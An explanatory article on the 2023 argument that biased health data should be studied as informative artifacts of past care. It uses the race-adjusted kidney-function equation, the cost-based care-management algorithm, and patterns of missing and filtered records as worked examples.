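# Biased health data as informative artifacts: the 2023 argument of Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi

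## What the 2023 article argues

Artificial intelligence systems in health care learn mostly from records of past care, such as diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and bills. Some groups of patients appear in these records less often than others, or with more missing entries, and where a group received worse treatment, the records reflect that too. Researchers commonly call such data biased and try to repair it before training a model. Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi (2023) proposed in *Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care* that developers should also study the faults, because they are evidence of how medicine has treated people.

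The article appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine on 31 August 2023 (volume 389, pages 833 to 838). Its three authors came from different fields. Kadija Ferryman, an anthropologist, was at the Berman Institute of Bioethics and the school of public health at Johns Hopkins, and had earlier led the study *Fairness in Precision Medicine* at the research institute Data & Society. Maxine Mackintosh, a data scientist, held posts at the government-owned company Genomics England and at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for medicine, was an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

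### How a model learns from past care

To build a predictive model, a developer takes the records of many past patients and chooses something in each record to serve as the right answer, called the label, such as a diagnosis of heart failure or a return to hospital within thirty days. An algorithm then searches the rest of the records for patterns that go with that label, and the finished model applies those patterns to new patients. The algorithm has access only to what someone wrote down about the patients, not to their actual state of health.

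Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, write that researchers in the field, themselves included, have assumed that the diagnoses in health data are correct, that devices measured what they were supposed to measure, and that patients got the treatment an expert should have given. Any of these assumptions can fail, and can fail more for one group than another. For example, pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, give inaccurate readings on darker skin when oxygen is low, which is when a correct reading matters.

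Treatment records are also an unreliable guide to what patients need. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI’s Biases* reports that 74% of white patients with broken bones receive painkillers in emergency departments, compared with 57% of Black patients. A model trained on those visits to recommend pain relief would probably recommend less of it for Black patients, and training it on ten times as many visits would not help. A test on other records from the same departments would score its recommendations as accurate, because the test would treat the recorded care as correct.

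Unrecorded events are a separate difficulty. Harrison (2022), in *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*, gives the example of "silent" heart attacks, which happen to an estimated 170,000 people in the United States each year, most of whom don't notice. If no clinician documents the attack, the training data show the patient as never having had one.

### Two meanings of "artifact"

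In medical imaging, and in data analysis generally, an artifact is a spurious trace, such as the bright streaks that a metal filling causes on a CT scan. Radiologists learn to recognise artifacts so that they can disregard them. Archaeologists use the same word for the objects they look for. *Excavation and Context*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, defines artifacts as objects that people used, modified or made, with examples including arrowheads, baskets, nails and glass bottles. Many of these objects were broken when their owners threw them away. Excavators try to leave a find in its original place, because a nail is far more useful as evidence when someone has recorded its position.

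The 2023 article uses the word "artifact" as archaeologists do. According to *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI* (Ouyang, 2023), a story MIT's news office ran two weeks after the article's publication, the authors regard skewed clinical data as objects that can reveal the practices, beliefs and values behind existing inequities in care. Ghassemi told Ouyang that the three had been discussing how machine-learning researchers treat problems with data "as irritations that need to be managed with a technical solution." They had tried comparing the data to an artifact that gives a partial view of past practice and to a cracked mirror, both of which allow for the picture being wrong in places.

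Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi criticise the programmers' adage "garbage in, garbage out" as lacking in nuance, according to Ouyang. It is reasonable to expect bad predictions from a model trained on bad records, but calling the records garbage suggests that they should be thrown away. Ferryman returned to this point in a later keynote to the Society for Imaging Informatics, whose members ordinarily try to remove artifacts. According to *SIIM*, a report on the talk by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Ferryman urged listeners not to throw out flawed data as garbage "because it can tell us really important things." One example was a lack of uniform terms in the records. A developer would normally standardise the terms, but the inconsistencies also provide information about how clinicians work.

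The comparison with archaeology is imperfect because archaeologists don't have to use the objects they study, whereas a hospital may want to train a model on records it has learned to distrust. Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi accept that such records need some repair after they have been interpreted.

### From the data to their history

The argument starts from the point that a health record reflects more than the patient's body. A blood-test result is on file because the patient could get to a clinic and pay for the visit, and because a clinician thought the test worth ordering. Ferryman told Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health that cost, travel time and justified distrust keep some people from having much of a record, and that those who do get care are not all treated alike. Ouyang's example from the article is an algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need, and so rated sicker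 Black patients as needing no more care than healthier white patients.

Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi then turn to the usual remedies. According to AuntMinnie's summary of the keynote, developers taking a technical approach may adjust the model's performance across groups, collect more data on some groups, draw on other sources, impute missing values (fill the blanks with estimates), or drop populations whose records are likely to have gaps. Ouyang adds synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to replace missing ones. All of these change the dataset or the model, but none requires anyone to find out why the data looked as they did. An imputed value may be a reasonable estimate, but it does not change practice at the clinic that failed to take the measurement. Dropping incomplete records is worse, on this view, because it removes the evidence of a problem along with the patients.

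In *Framing Inequity in Health Technology*, a review for the Social Science Research Council, Ferryman (2022) compared repairing one biased medical tool after another to playing Whac-A-Mole. If the processes that skewed the first dataset continue, they will skew the next one.

Repairing the data can leave a cause unexamined, though not every gap has a cause worth examining. If a laboratory changes its software and a month of results goes missing, imputation is enough. But a developer cannot tell which gaps matter by looking at the blank cells, so somebody has to find out why the data are missing. The case for the artifact approach rests more on this need to investigate than on any claim that all missing data conceal an injustice.

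Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi want developers to investigate biased data with an interdisciplinary group. According to AuntMinnie's report, the group begins by examining the history of the data. If measurements have been adjusted for the patient's race, the group asks why, whether the adjustment has changed since, and how clinicians use it. The developers then use the answers to revise the model's assumptions or the problem itself. For missing data, the group looks into why the data are missing and how undertreatment and exclusion differ between populations. It also works to teach people about structural barriers to care. New AI tools follow "as necessary".

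Problem formulation is the stage at which a team decides what its model will predict, for which patients, and from which recorded quantity. Ghassemi told Ouyang that anyone building a model for clinical use should bring in a bioethicist or a suitably trained clinician "reasonably early on in problem formulation", because computer scientists often lack a full picture of the social and historical factors behind their data. Once a team has settled on a poor target, all its later work goes into predicting that target more precisely. Ferryman told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dispelling Disparities* (2023) that AI is very good at recognising patterns, and that the risk comes when the data contain patterns for which "we may not have context".

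Ferryman gave Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health the example of a developer who wants to build a tool to diagnose multiple sclerosis. Before working with the data, the developer should learn that doctors tend to underdiagnose the disease in minority groups; as Ferryman put it, "the social problems we have are part of the medical evidence, too." The developer then checks the training records and may find that a model built on them would give Black patients lower risk scores simply because fewer of them have a recorded diagnosis. Ferryman suggests calibrating the model to produce more false positives, which means some people will go for further tests and turn out not to have the disease. The developer then validates the model on as diverse a group as possible and periodically reviews whether the tool is narrowing or widening the existing disparity.

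The remedy in that example is an ordinary technical one, changing the model's decision threshold. The history gave a reason to move the threshold and showed which direction to move it, but not how far. That depends on how many needless scans a health system will accept to avoid each missed case, which can't be determined from the records.

At other times, the inquiry may lead away from the model altogether. Ghassemi and Nsoesie described an algorithm for predicting which patients would miss appointments. Removing personal details did not make it fair, because it still used earlier missed appointments, and people miss appointments when they cannot pay for transport or childcare. Help with such needs, including housing, cut no-shows by an average of 9% across 12 clinics. A developer who asked only how to predict no-shows more evenly would not have found that the problem was partly a lack of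 transport and childcare.

### What the authors do not claim

Ouyang writes that Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi do not want to enshrine biased datasets or leave biased algorithms unrepaired, and that good training data remain essential to safe clinical models. The article points to the role of the US National Institutes of Health in ethical data practice, and Ghassemi praised the agency for collecting information on environmental and social influences on health that researchers had undervalued. The article also treats missing data as a harm. *Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care* (Azizi, Vedelli and Anand, 2023), a letter to the same journal, opens by noting that the article acknowledges a lack of data on race and ethnicity across the whole health care system, particularly for underserved populations.

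The relationship between the technical and artifact approaches is somewhat unclear. Ferryman told the keynote audience that thinking of data as artifacts means moving away from the idea that technical means can solve bias in AI, but then said that nobody should stop imputing data or building better datasets. AuntMinnie accordingly calls the artifact approach "complementary or alternative". Ouyang describes the technical approach as "augmented" by a social and historical one, and that reading fits the multiple sclerosis example much better. Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi reject the belief that technical repair is sufficient.

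### From "political" to "informative" artifacts

Ferryman had already described health data as artifacts in a short post published on a University of Oslo website on 7 February 2022 (Ferryman 2022). The post begins with an online conference talk about a machine-learning tool for detecting prostate cancer. Ferryman, who has several relatives with the disease, asked the speaker how the team had taken racial disparities into account. The speaker replied that the dataset was representative, with racial and ethnic groups present in proportion.

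Ferryman explains in the post why that answer falls short. In the United States, Black men develop and die of prostate cancer at higher rates than white men. They are also less likely to receive a diagnostic MRI or treatment that follows the guidelines, and they wait longer between diagnosis and treatment. Ferryman acknowledges that some research looks for biological contributions to the difference, but there is also evidence that Black and white men who receive similar care have similar outcomes. A dataset can therefore include the right share of Black patients and still largely record the late and inferior care they received.

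A second example came from the *Fairness in Precision Medicine* interviews. One interviewee said that lung cancer screening guidelines made it harder for Black people in the United States to get screened. In clinical data, Black patients more often arrive with advanced disease, and Ferryman thinks the lack of early screening is a likely reason. The evidence in the post is thin, since it consists of one interviewee's explanation and a probable link. The example still illustrates the argument well, because adding patients to the dataset would not change the guidelines. A model trained on such records could treat late-stage disease as a characteristic of Black patients when it partly resulted from who had been offered a scan.

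Ferryman concluded from these cases that people building health AI should stop using the language of bias. Ferryman described health data as "political artifacts", meaning that systems of power shape the data and the data help shape those systems. The post quotes the researcher Kinjal Dave, who warned that talk of bias draws attention to the intentions of individual technologists and away from the power of the institutions they work for. Ferryman also called for teams to include anthropologists, sociologists and historians, and the 2023 article makes largely the same recommendation.

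The 2023 article does not repeat the call to drop the word "bias", and its title includes "biased data". That position had already softened by 1 March 2022, three weeks after the post, when Ferryman's review for the Social Science Research Council came out. The review treats "data bias" as a useful but limited way of framing the problem, and offers the study of racialization, the making and maintaining of racial hierarchies, as a complement. It also traces the political sense of "artifact" to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who applied the word to technologies, such as bridges and harvesting machines, that give some people power over others. The 2023 article instead uses the archaeological sense, in which an artifact is an object such as a potsherd.

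Keeping the word "bias" has some advantages. Regulators already use it; the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 action plan for AI devices, which Ferryman cited in the keynote, noted a need for better ways to evaluate algorithmic bias. Statisticians have exact definitions of selection bias, measurement bias and confounding, and methods for dealing with each, and Ghassemi and Nsoesie had recommended that medical machine learning borrow them. Keeping the word also lets a team investigate where its selection bias came from as an extra task within a job it already understands, instead of mostly having to change its vocabulary.

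The drawback is that "biased data" still locates the fault in the data, which was Ferryman's complaint in 2022. "Informative" is also a much milder word than "political". In the keynote, Ferryman described data as artifacts that "reflect society and social experiences"; the earlier claim that data also shape systems of power had moved to a part of the talk about information technologies in general. Dave's objection has less force against Ghassemi, whose 2022 paper with Nsoesie defines bias broadly enough to include systemic neglect and institutional policies. But most developers will read "bias" in its statistical sense. The artifact approach is also easy to skip when it is presented as a complement to technical fixes. A hospital with a deadline can impute its missing values, put off consulting historians, and still report that it has dealt with bias.

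## The kidney-function equation and race-corrected data

Some values in a health record have been adjusted for the patient's race before any developer sees them. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race correction as building clinical algorithms or guidelines whose output changes with the patient's race or ethnicity. Ouyang reports that Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi acknowledge it can be hard to tell whether a dataset contains corrected values. Their example is the equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function.

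### From creatinine to an estimate

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Clinicians can measure it directly by injecting a substance such as iohexol and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but this is too slow for routine care. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when filtration slows. Muscular people also make more creatinine, so patients with the same blood level can have different filtration rates. An equation uses the creatinine level, along with information such as age and sex, to estimate the rate (eGFR).

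A race adjustment entered the calculation in 1999. It rested on some studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a new equation that kept a multiplier for Black patients. The formula, as *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* sets it out, first divides the patient's creatinine level, in milligrams per decilitre, by 0.9 for a man or 0.7 for a woman. If the resulting ratio r is above 1, as it is in anyone with serious kidney disease, then:

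eGFR = 141 × r^−1.209 × 0.993^age

If r is below 1, its exponent is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women instead. The equation then multiplies the result by 1.018 for women and by 1.159 for Black patients.

The 1.159 came from a regression. The collaboration pooled direct GFR measurements from 8,254 participants in ten studies and fitted the logarithm of GFR to creatinine, age, sex and race. Because the model used a logarithm, its race term became a multiplier of GFR. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, Black participants had measured GFRs about 16% higher than other participants. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* traces the factor to this difference.

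Ouyang describes the explanation for this difference as a blanket assumption that Black people have more muscle. The equation has no term for muscle, so it raised a slight Black woman's estimated kidney function by the full 15.9% but did not raise a white weightlifter's.

The make-up of the pooled studies is another reason for caution. Prospective kidney donors, who have to be healthy, made up 17% of the non-Black participants but less than 3% of the Black participants. Diabetes affected 37% of the non-Black participants and 11% of the Black participants. Race in this dataset therefore partly reflected which study a person had joined.

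In 2021 the collaboration refitted the equation to the same data without race:

eGFR = 142 × r^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The ratio r is defined as before, and this line again applies when r is above 1. When r is below 1, the exponent is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The factor for women is now 1.012.

### One patient at the transplant threshold

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the 2009 equation without the race multiplier gives 141 × (3.5/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^60, or about 17.9. The multiplier raises this to 20.8. The 2021 equation gives 19.2 regardless of his race.

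In the United States, a kidney patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant once eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time counts heavily toward priority on the list. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, notes that Black patients listed before dialysis had less qualifying time under the 2009 equation. The man in the example would have qualified as a white patient but not as a Black one. He would have reached 20 at a creatinine level of about 3.2 as a white patient and about 3.6 as a Black patient. As a Black patient, he began to build up waiting time only when his eGFR fell to 17.3 on the scale used for everyone else. If he was losing two points a year, this delayed his start by about sixteen months.

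### Two ways to handle the corrected values

A developer who wants to predict which patients with kidney disease will need a transplant might have ten years of hospital records, with eGFR among the inputs. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026) that before 2021, laboratories typically reported two estimates, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The dataset may contain either estimate, unlabeled. When the laboratory changes equations, the eGFR of a Black patient like the man above drops from 20.8 to 19.2, and that of a white man with the same blood test result rises from 17.9 to 19.2. Neither man's kidneys have changed, but a model that uses trends would treat both shifts as changes in health.

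A developer taking the technical approach might adjust the model's performance for Black patients or gather more of their records. But more records from the same years would contain the same multiplier. The CKD-EPI researchers came close to testing this remedy when they developed the race-free equation. They varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, which changed the size of the error in each group but not the gap between the groups.

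Under the artifact approach, the developer first looks into the correction's history. The correction came from the regression and the muscle-mass assumption, and it changed in 2021, though not in the same way everywhere. *CYSTATIN C*, an article on monitoring kidney disease in people with diabetes, reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation but leaves out the values for Black patients. Clinicians used the estimate at fixed cut-offs, including 60 for diagnosing chronic kidney disease and 20 for transplant waiting time.

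With that information, the developer can discard the stored estimates and recalculate them from creatinine, age and sex. This corrects the inputs, but the dates of referral, diagnosis and listing still reflect the number the clinician saw at the time. A model trained to predict "joined the transplant list" will therefore still learn the delay. Kidney failure might be a better label. A developer who knew only that the model did worse for Black patients would have had little reason to suspect the original one. Ghassemi told Ouyang that researchers should be prepared to investigate race correction as part of their work.

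### Giving back lost waiting time

The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, barred race-based eGFR calculations in June 2022. That helped future candidates but left those already listed with the waiting time the old equation had given them. On 5 December 2022 the board approved a correction to those waiting times, which took effect a month later, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. The policy was in force almost eight months before Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi published their article, so it did not derive from the article.

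Hospitals had to search old records for evidence that a Black candidate's eGFR had been above 20 and would have been 20 or less without the race term. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) keeps that condition, which the man in the example meets. OPTN accepts as proof either a recalculation or the pair of values for Black and non-Black patients. The paired values on an old laboratory report are a nuisance to anyone building a dataset, but they can establish when a patient should have started to accrue waiting time.

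Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the effects in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. Their analysis covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 received extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, according to HealthDay. The median gain was 1.7 years, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and 7,484 of those patients had received a kidney by the end of the study. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off.

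The rate for other candidates did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. That is probably right about their overall rate, but transplants were increasing throughout the period, and each kidney that went to a candidate with restored time would otherwise have gone to someone else. The study compared rates before and after a national policy, without random assignment, so other changes at the time could account for part of the rise.

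Fewer than one in three Black candidates received an adjustment, which surprised Khazanchi. Some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so there was no earlier test to find. Some hospitals may also have lacked the staff to search for years-old results held by other health systems. The adjustment therefore depends on a patient having had earlier care and on someone finding the record. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* also notes that transplant centres have used the adjustment unevenly. In September 2025 the network began requiring every kidney programme to keep a written protocol listing the sources it will search. Programmes had until 11 September 2026 to tell candidates registered since January 2024 whether they were eligible.

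### The cost in accuracy

One objection to removing the multiplier is that it corrected a real difference in the data, so the estimates are worse without it. The CKD-EPI researchers tested this by comparing each estimate with a direct measurement in 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres, followed by the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

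| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high; 85.1% | 0.5 too high; 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low; 86.4% | 0.5 too high; 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low; 87.2% | 3.9 too high; 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low; 90.5% | 2.9 too high; 90.8% |

The objection is partly correct. With creatinine alone, the gap in median error between the groups grew from 3.2 under the old equation to 7.6 under the new one. Simply deleting the multiplier, as some hospitals had done, produced the largest error of the three approaches for Black patients.

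The direction of an error in estimated kidney function matters as well as its size. An estimate that is too low can lead to earlier diagnosis and a place on the transplant list, but it can also rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. The researchers projected that the new creatinine equation would raise the number of Black adults in the United States with chronic kidney disease from 4.56 to 5.18 million, and lower the number among other adults from 25.17 to 22.02 million. Some of the about 3 million people no longer counted as having the disease may get treatment later than they should.

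Adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, avoids much of this problem. An equation that used both markers and left out race reduced the gap to 3.0 and put about 90% of estimates in each group within 30% of the measured rate. Measuring a second substance is a technical remedy, but the history of the muscle-mass assumption is a good reason to choose one that depends less on muscle.

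Whether a model should use race is also a general statistical question. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, proposed a test of whether a group benefits when a model uses its members' characteristics. The developer trains one model with the group attributes and a generic one without them. Writing R for a group's expected error, the attributes pass if two conditions hold for every group g:

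R(generic model) − R(model told g) ≥ 0

R(model told some other group) − R(model told g) ≥ 0

A group should do no worse when its members disclose their group identity than when they withhold it or claim to belong to another group.

Models fail this test because training minimises error over the whole population. In one constructed example, young men and old women have a disease, while young women and old men do not. Adding one adjustment for age and another for sex to a generic model cuts the total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 errors fall on young women, whom the generic model had classified correctly. A single multiplier for race carries a similar risk because it applies the same adjustment to everyone in the group.

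The most common kind of model made significantly more errors for at least one group on four of six clinical datasets. Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, public databases of hospital records from Boston. Adding race and sex to a model that predicted death lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 8.1 points for White men but rose by 2.7 points for Black men. The model was wrong more than half the time for Black women, yet a separate model trained only on Black women cut their error rate by 33.1 points. Group membership was useful in this case, but adding it as a single term was a poor way to use it. The test set had only about 400 patients across six groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

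The two CKD-EPI creatinine equations are almost an ideal pair for the first condition, since the researchers fitted them to the same data with and without race. The race term, a multiplier applied only to Black patients, clearly improved accuracy for non-Black participants. For Black participants, it turned an underestimate into an overestimate of about the same size. With the race term, slightly fewer of their estimates fell within 30% of the true value and slightly more fell in the right disease stage, but either difference could be due to chance.

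Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend including race in a clinical model only when there is evidence of a gain, while continuing to collect it so that developers can measure performance by group. They also warn that a race term can make health differences between groups look like fixed traits, which discourages people from addressing their causes. Their test assumes that every group wants the most accurate prediction, but a patient waiting for a kidney may be better off with a low estimate of kidney function. Ghassemi told Ouyang that there is "no single right solution" on including self-reported race in a risk score, and that the answer has to fit the evidence.

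### Race correction in 2025 and 2026

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), but the change is far from complete. The National Academies list tools in nine specialties that have used race correction or still do, including calculators for heart-failure risk, fractures and surgical complications.

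Lung testing has a history much like the kidney equation's. Most spirometers, which measure how much air a person can breathe out, assume a lung capacity 10 to 15% smaller in Black people and 4 to 6% smaller in Asian people. The correction is built into the software, so physicians often don't know it is there. The belief behind it goes back to slavery, when the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed a 20% deficiency in Black people's lung function. An international group published race-neutral equations in 2022. The National Academies cite research that found the new equations about as accurate as the old ones at predicting respiratory outcomes, even though the new ones change millions of people's disease classification, eligibility for certain jobs or disability pay.

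A proposed class action over the kidney equation accuses the United Network for Organ Sharing, a non-profit that has long managed the transplant system, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. The organisation wants the case dismissed, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

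Federal policy has meanwhile turned against the use of race in transplant decisions. A rule from the US Medicare agency, effective 1 July 2026, states that organ allocation "should not be made on the basis of race", as quoted by The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet. The rule governs a payment programme, not the waiting-time adjustment, though candidates qualify for the adjustment only if the network's computer system lists them as Black or African American.

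## Spending and missing records as evidence of unequal care

The old kidney equation put a distorted number into patients' records. But even an accurate medical bill can mislead a developer who uses it to measure how ill someone is, as happened with the spending algorithm that Ouyang describes.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, which Harrison identifies as a product of the company Optum. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following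 year. Hospitals treated this predicted cost as a proxy for the patient's need, which nobody had measured.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, who received primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared each patient's score with later costs and later health, which they measured using diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

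The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. An audit of the cost predictions alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm passed over. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working algorithm would probably produce a much smaller increase, because the simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which an algorithm can only predict.

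The technical remedy was to change the label, which is the outcome the algorithm predicts. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only that label. The table describes the 3% of patients who scored highest under each one.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
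| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost then cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%, without requiring more patients or a new training method.

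The artifact approach starts from the spending gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Raw averages would have hidden this gap because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits than white patients and almost twice as many emergency visits.

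Lower spending doesn't prove worse care, since some white patients might have received treatment they didn't need. But at the same level of health, less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Together with the poorly controlled diabetes and blood pressure, this suggests that many Black patients received too little early care. A better label puts more of them into the programme, but it doesn't remove whatever kept them from seeing a specialist.

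Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of medicine, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. The trial is good evidence that the relationship with the doctor matters, but neither it nor the hospital's data can show how much of the $1,801 gap each cause accounts for. A hospital would need to know this before choosing between, for example, paying for transport and changing how it recruits doctors.

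The replacement label can also understate illness. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthy.

### When nobody ran the test

In an invented example, a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B. Clinics test 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The test is always right, and within each group, ill and healthy people are equally likely to be tested. Out of 1,000 people in each group, 100 are ill, but the records show 80 cases in group A and 50 in group B. A developer who counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy will find disease rates of 8% and 5%, and a model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for group B.

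Records on a million people from each group would show 80,000 and 50,000 cases. The rates would still be 8% and 5%, and the developer would be more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

Dropping the people without a test result would solve the problem in this example. Clinics found 80 cases among 800 people tested in group A and 50 among 500 in group B, which is 10% in both. Imputing the missing results from each group's tested members would give the same rate. Both remedies work because I assumed that illness did not affect who got tested, which the records cannot confirm. If clinics in group B had tested everyone with symptoms, the 500 untested people might all be healthy, and the true rate would be 5%. The same records would also fit a rate of 55%, if all the untested people were ill.

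Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on things the record contains, such as a patient's group. Data are "missing not at random" when the gaps depend on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) explain in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that a developer cannot tell which kind is present from the observed data alone.

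They describe three ways a group can end up with more gaps in its data. Its members may have less access to care, guidelines may recommend a test only for symptoms typical of a different group, or doctors may record a result only when they expect it to be abnormal. The researchers simulated each situation in an artificial population with a small minority group, then compared ways of filling the gaps. One method estimated each missing value from the patient's other values, and a second also used the patient's group.

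The two imputation methods were about equally accurate for the population as a whole. For the minority, using group membership improved accuracy when values were missing because of poor access to care, and reduced it when they were missing because guidelines fit the group poorly. A developer needs to know why values are missing to choose a good imputation method.

### Dropping incomplete records

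Researchers often avoid imputation by keeping only patients with fairly complete records. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 such filters, one at a time, to four databases covering about 12 million patients. Some filters required at least one diagnosis, prescription or outpatient visit, and others required a minimum period of observation.

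At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, limiting the data to patients with a recorded medication left 33% of 4 million patients, and requiring six years of observation left 18%. Before filtering, Black patients made up 15.8% of the hospital's Black and white patients combined. Sixteen of the 19 filters reduced that share by a statistically significant amount. Even a tiny reduction can be significant in a database this large, so the result is better evidence that the reductions were consistent than that they were large. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, the filters affected American Indian and Alaska Native patients most, followed by Black patients.

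Columbia had no recorded race for 60% of its patients, and these patients were among the most likely to fail the filters. Any comparison of racial groups leaves them out. Losses were more even in All of Us, a US research programme that deliberately recruits people from underrepresented groups. However, the observation-period filters removed about 98% of its participants.

A sparse record can belong to a healthy person who has no reason to see a doctor or to a sick person who cannot get to one. Acitores Cortina and colleagues note that filters may therefore favour sicker patients as well as those with better access. Emily Getzen and Qi Long, who study incomplete records at the University of Pennsylvania, told the university's health economics institute (Penn LDI) that people with poor access may also visit several clinics, each holding only part of their history.

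Gaps also appear after patients reach hospital. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, counted measurements during the first 24 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III, the older of the Boston databases. After adjustment for severity of illness and other characteristics, white patients had an average of 34.2 blood pressure readings, Black patients 32.8 and Hispanic patients 32.4. The researchers call such patterns "consistent with implicit bias". Their caution is suitable because the difference is only about one or two readings a day, and the adjustment may have missed some medical reasons for it.

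### Using a model to look for unequal care

Ferryman has suggested that AI could help find unequal care. Harrison reports that if an algorithm is less accurate for women and people with public insurance, Ferryman sees that as a sign of inequitable care. The AI then becomes "almost sort of the starting point" for understanding bias in medicine.

Ferryman was referring to a 2020 study that Harrison does not name. The closest match in content is *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* by Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, but that paper came out in February 2019. Ferryman may instead have meant *Treating health disparities with artificial intelligence*, a 2020 article by Chen, Joshi and Ghassemi that argues algorithms can help identify and correct disparities, or a 2020 study of chest X-rays.

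In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a model on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. It made more errors for women than for men, and many more for publicly insured patients than for privately insured ones. A second model used 4,214 notes from a New England hospital to predict which psychiatric patients would return within 30 days. That model made more errors for privately insured patients than for publicly insured ones.

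The model made more errors for whichever insurance group had the outcome more often. Publicly insured patients died more often in hospital, and privately insured patients returned more often to the psychiatric unit. This difference in rates is a simpler explanation for the errors than worse care, which would mean that publicly insured patients were getting worse intensive care and privately insured patients worse psychiatric care. A model that predicts survival for everyone will be wrong for 12% of patients in a group where 12% die, and for 6% in a group where 6% die, even if both groups receive identical care.

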